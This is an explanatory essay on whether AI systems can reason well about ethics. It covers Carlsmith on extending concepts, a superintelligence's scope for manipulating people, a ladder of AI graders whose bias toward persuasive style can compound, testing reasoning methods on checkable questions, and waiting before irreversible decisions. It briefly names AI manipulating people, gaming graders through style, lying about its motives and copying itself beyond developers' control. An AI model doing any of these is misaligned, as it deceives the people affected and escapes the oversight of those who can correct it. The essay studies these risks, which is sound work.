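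Sometimes there may be no objectively correct way to extend a concept. Carlsmith's example is whether scientists may use pigs in medical experiments. Two people with the same values could refine them differently and reach different verdicts. People may still want AI to extend their values in the way they would endorse on reflection, which Carlsmith calls "human-like philosophy". Teaching it to an AI may be more like raising a child in a culture than teaching mathematics. But cultures and individuals reflect differently, so someone would have to decide whose way the AI should learn.

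Carlsmith separates the *capability* to do this kind of philosophy well from the *disposition* to do it rather than some other kind. He expects a superintelligence to have the capability because it would be better than humans at nearly everything. It could predict how people would extend their idea of honesty after long reflection, but it might not care about the prediction, just as Dung's superintelligence writes excellent ethics papers and has no interest in acting on them. Developers may still need to work on capability because they will rely on weaker systems before any superintelligence exists.

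Getting the right disposition may be especially hard in ethics. If there is one best way to judge whether a new technology is safe, an AI might learn it from training in other subjects, but it is less likely to pick up reasoning peculiar to humans. Carlsmith suggests training AI more on good examples of people applying a principle to a new case during a real decision than on academic papers. Researchers could also let AI systems reflect on their own values, and perhaps modify themselves, in a safely contained setting, and study the results.

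An AI that reasoned in exactly the way people would endorse could still be wrong if moral realism is true and human reflection leads away from the truth. In another interview with Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog leans towards telling AI to do what is objectively good rather than what humans would want on reflection, though he expects the two to converge. If they don't, people would have no obvious way to tell an AI that had found the moral truth from one that had stopped reasoning the way humans do.

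### Deciding what counts as manipulation

Carlsmith's main example of a philosophical question with enormous stakes is what counts as manipulation. Brainwashing clearly does, but it is harder to say whether an emotional speech does. Advertisers can partly predict how their customers will react, and parents can do the same with their children. A superintelligence could predict people's reactions far better, so even one that wanted to avoid manipulating anyone would constantly face choices for which human experience gives little guidance.

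Suppose an AI knows that a patient will agree to an operation if told the survival rate and refuse if told the death rate, though both are accurate. The AI could ask the patient which description is fairer, but it may also know that the answer depends on how it asks, so explaining the problem would give it another opportunity to manipulate the patient. This is realistic, since even professional philosophers chose differently between disease programmes depending on whether researchers described the outcomes as deaths or as lives saved. Giving both rates would help here, but a superintelligence might know hundreds of less obvious ways to influence the decision.

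Carlsmith adds that an AI may be unable to consult people because there is no time or because the situation is too complicated for any human to understand, for example if the AI is deciding how to interact with a million other programs. In such cases the AI must be both able and inclined to extend the concept of manipulation in a way people would accept if they could follow the details. Carlsmith would consider it an existential catastrophe if AI systems failed at this and ended up systematically manipulating humanity.

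### Mistakes people can survive

Carlsmith does not think that most philosophical mistakes by AI would be catastrophic. An AI does not need a subtle theory to classify killing everyone as wrong, or to recognise that it should not lie about its motives or copy itself to computers outside its developers' control. An AI that does none of these things can often ask people when it is unsure. Humans also get philosophical questions wrong all the time, from whether a hot dog is a sandwich to whether a fetus is a person. These mistakes can do serious harm, but people usually have a chance to change their minds.

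An AI's concept of honesty does not have to match ours perfectly. If the two differ only in rare cases, the AI may still be honest whenever it matters. The difference becomes more dangerous if the AI tries to maximise honesty. Yudkowsky has argued that even an attempt to build a paperclip maximiser would fail, because the machine would be drawn to borderline objects that it counted as paperclips and we did not. An AI that tries to behave honestly, rather than maximise honesty, has less reason to look for such cases.

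Carlsmith adds that borderline cases often matter less. People who value life may be unsure whether a computer pattern that copies itself is alive, but it lacks most of what they value in living things. Yet whether fish suffer may also look like a borderline question, and a wrong answer affects enormous numbers of them.

Carlsmith worries most about mistakes that people cannot correct. Early decisions about settling space or governing the world after the arrival of advanced AI might be very hard to reverse. An AI with a bad theory of decision-making might also start a disastrous conflict or give in to a threat it should have resisted. But he rejects the idea that anyone has to solve all of philosophy now, or even know exactly how to solve it. He thinks people need to take the next few steps well, as they have always needed to.

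### A 60% chance of finding the answers

In a July 2026 guest essay for Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog estimates a roughly 60% chance that people could, in principle, create AI systems that can answer major moral questions correctly. He does not say when. Even if the systems don't find the right answers, he thinks they will probably get closer than humans do.

He argues in part that philosophy doesn't depend on laboratory experiments, so millions of AI systems could make progress without waiting for results. They could also invent better ways to train philosophical AI than anyone has yet thought of. He concedes that this second hope may be circular, because people might need reliable answers to unverifiable questions before they could tell which training method works.

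He thinks current models are better at philosophy than most undergraduates but worse than PhD students. He expects later models to become at least somewhat better than the best human philosophers at raising objections and stating claims precisely. That would not settle disputes that the best philosophers have never agreed on, but it could make AI a more careful decision-maker than most governments.

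One objection is that some philosophical knowledge may require consciousness. A being that has never felt pain might not understand why pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog replies that models learn many human intuitions from their training data and already agree that pointless pain is bad. But a model that only copies this judgment may not know how to extend it to new kinds of pain. If learned intuitions are not enough, he suggests building conscious AI to do the moral reflection, which would require developers to know how to make a machine conscious.

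The 60% figure is a personal judgment, and he gives a good reason to doubt it when he admits that reflection may only make beliefs more coherent. A successful plan has to correct a reasoner's starting points as well as its inconsistencies. He describes two plans.

### A ladder of graders

The *escalating ladder* relies on the fact that people can often recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Many philosophers can see that Parfit's work is excellent, for example, although they could not have written it. The plan has four steps:

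1. Human philosophers design tests and grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning.
2. Developers use the grades to train systems that are somewhat better than most human philosophers.
3. Those systems design tests for the next generation and grade it.
4. The process continues for as long as each generation can recognise philosophy better than its own.

Graders are supposed to reward skill, not agreement with their own views, though they may treat an absurd conclusion, such as that the Earth is flat, as a sign that something has gone wrong. Developers could also train several different AIs as graders and place most trust in conclusions that the resulting systems agree on.

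The plan can fail if graders reward persuasive style. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training on human approval made wrong answers more convincing without making the models better at their tasks. A simple model shows when this would ruin the ladder. Suppose a grader's mark is

mark = quality + *b* × persuasiveness

where *b* measures how much style influences the grader. Quality and persuasiveness vary independently and by the same amount among the candidates in each generation. The table uses units in which graders who ignored style would raise quality by 1 per generation.

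| Graders | Gain in quality after ten generations | Gain in persuasiveness after ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore style (*b* = 0) | 10.0 | 0 |
| Always have a slight weakness for style (*b* = 0.5) | 8.9 | 4.5 |
| Start at *b* = 0.5, which grows by half each generation | 3.9 | 8.5 |

If the graders' bias toward style stays constant, it only slows progress. It becomes a serious danger if each generation learns to give style more weight than its graders did and passes on the larger bias. In the last row, nearly all the improvement in quality comes in the first five generations, but the marks keep rising after that. Human philosophers could check for this by regrading samples from later generations, but the style might sway them at least as much, and eventually they would be unable to follow the arguments.

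Graders may also penalise strange conclusions. One concern raised in the interview with Bentham's Bulldog was that selecting against answers humans find weird could lock in something mediocre. If English judges had graded moral essays in 1785, they would probably have failed Jeremy Bentham's essay on sex between men. The instruction to mark reasoning and not conclusions is meant to prevent this, but the exception for absurd conclusions still allows this bias, because people disagree about which conclusions are absurd.

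Recognising good philosophy may also stop being easier than producing it. Checking that a chess move is best is about as hard as finding it, because both require working through the opponent's replies. Philosophical arguments may be similar if whether each one succeeds depends on objections nobody has raised yet. Fin Moorhouse, who conducted the interview, doubted that AI systems could evaluate their successors as well as the plan requires. Bentham's Bulldog answers in his essay that it would be surprising if an advantage found in many fields suddenly disappeared. But it might disappear gradually, and graders who had lost it would not notice, because they would see fewer faults.

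Finally, skilful philosophers may never converge, since the best possible Kantian and the best possible utilitarian might reason equally well. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that a good enough philosopher would see which moral theory is true, just as a competent biologist can see that evolution is true. He adds that people already know many things that no formal test of reasoning could establish. However, biologists can examine fossils and DNA, and the ladder gives moral philosophers no similar evidence.

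### Choosing methods on questions with known answers

The other plan does have an outside test. Bentham's Bulldog credits the plan to the researcher Carl Shulman and considers it arguably the most promising. Developers would first train several superintelligent AIs with different *epistemic constitutions*, or sets of rules for forming beliefs. The AIs might differ, for example, in whether they trust intuitions about particular cases or general principles, and in whether they prefer simple theories or a closer fit to the data. Developers would then test them on mathematics, physical science, forecasting and other questions with checkable answers, ask the best performers philosophical questions, and trust their answers.

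This plan removes much of the temptation to reward style, since eloquence does not make a forecast come true, but a method that works for physics may not work for ethics. Suppose developers test 100 constitutions. The best performer on checkable questions will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above average on them. If the correlation between skill at checkable questions and skill at philosophy is 0.8, that constitution should on average be 2 standard deviations above average at philosophy, but only 0.5 if the correlation is 0.2. Nobody can measure this correlation without already knowing the answers to philosophical questions.

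The trolley studies give some reason to doubt that skill at reasoning puzzles with correct answers carries over well to ethics. Philosophers did unusually well on such puzzles, but the order of the cases affected their moral verdicts as much as other people's. Developers could look for further evidence by choosing the constitutions whose AIs do best at mathematics and physics, then checking whether those AIs are also best at history or at forecasting elections. If their advantage shrinks as the subjects become less similar to mathematics and physics, developers should not expect much of it to extend to ethics.

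A more basic problem is that two systems could use identical scientific methods but start from different intuitions, with only one caring about animal suffering. They would give the same answers in physics and make the same forecasts, so tests of this kind could not distinguish them. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that the right moral view may depend on having the right intuitions. He replies that a superintelligence might have better intuitions than we do because it would lack common human biases, such as the tendency to neglect large numbers. This is plausible for errors that also cause mistakes on checkable questions, like Huemer's puzzle about folding paper, but it does not help with intuitions that affect nothing checkable.

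He also suggests combining the views of the best systems, so that the result doesn't depend entirely on the peculiarities of one constitution. That would reduce errors the systems don't share. But if the test favours systems with similar constitutions, they may share errors that combining their views wouldn't remove.

In an online exchange with Dai, Shulman argued that AI could greatly strengthen the processes that correct errors in science. In his view, AI labour would be cheap enough to cross-examine every claim in philosophy as well as science, check it for consistency and test related forecasts. He expects this to produce strong agreement. Dai answered that people understand scientific method much better than philosophical method, so he would be surprised if the same techniques worked equally well for both. Shulman's techniques should at least expose contradictions and false factual premises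 in philosophy, as they do in science. Dai's doubt applies most strongly to disputes that remain after those errors are removed.

### Waiting until AI is wiser

If nobody can be sure these plans will work, it may be better to postpone irreversible decisions. In 80,000 Hours' *Joe Carlsmith on navigating serious philosophical confusion*, Carlsmith says people who may be badly confused can try to put future generations in a better position to answer philosophical questions. Those generations might be smarter and better informed, and have much more time. A similar proposal for AI is that even a well-intentioned system should become wiser before it makes irreversible decisions in unfamiliar areas.

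To be useful, this advice has to specify what "wiser" means. Some of it is knowledge of subjects on which a mistake could be permanent:

- which beings are conscious, and which of them matter morally
- how to deal with threats, promises and tiny chances of vast rewards
- how to act when one is unsure which moral theory is true, or whether any is
- how to advise people without manipulating them

Wisdom also includes knowing when to rely on a way of thinking. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* defines wisdom as the ability to predict what would happen to an agent who used a given rule for planning or reasoning. A wise agent could foresee, for instance, that a rule of paying every stranger who promises a large enough reward would attract muggers. The essay argues that human-level and superhuman AI would be wise in this sense. That seems likely, because prediction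 is one of AI's greatest strengths. But a paperclip maximiser could be equally wise by this definition, so the list above would also need to include some concern for others.

Waiting has a price as well. Suppose a decision is worth *V* if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. Waiting raises the chance of getting it right from *p* to *q* but loses a share *c* of the value, perhaps because people suffer in the meantime. It is better to wait if

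*q*(1 − *c*) > *p*

If waiting raises the chance of a correct decision from 40% to 50%, it is worthwhile as long as it loses less than a fifth of the value at stake. The loss could be much larger if a rival is likely to make the decision first. If reflection only makes a system more confident in its mistakes, waiting does not raise the chance of a correct decision.

It would also be hard to know when to stop waiting, since Dai's theoretical computer gives no sign that it has reached its final answer. This matters less if people can reverse their decisions. Moorhouse and Bentham's Bulldog discussed whether humans should keep the power to take back control after handing major decisions to AI, or should bind themselves in advance. Keeping that power would let people correct a mistaken AI, but it would also let them overrule a correct one because they disliked its conclusions.

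Carlsmith hopes to build AI that follows instructions and doesn't go rogue, then use it to help with harder philosophical problems, such as how to settle space. But the people working on those problems would talk to advanced AI every day, and it could already influence their conclusions. The AI would therefore need a good enough understanding of manipulation before that work began.
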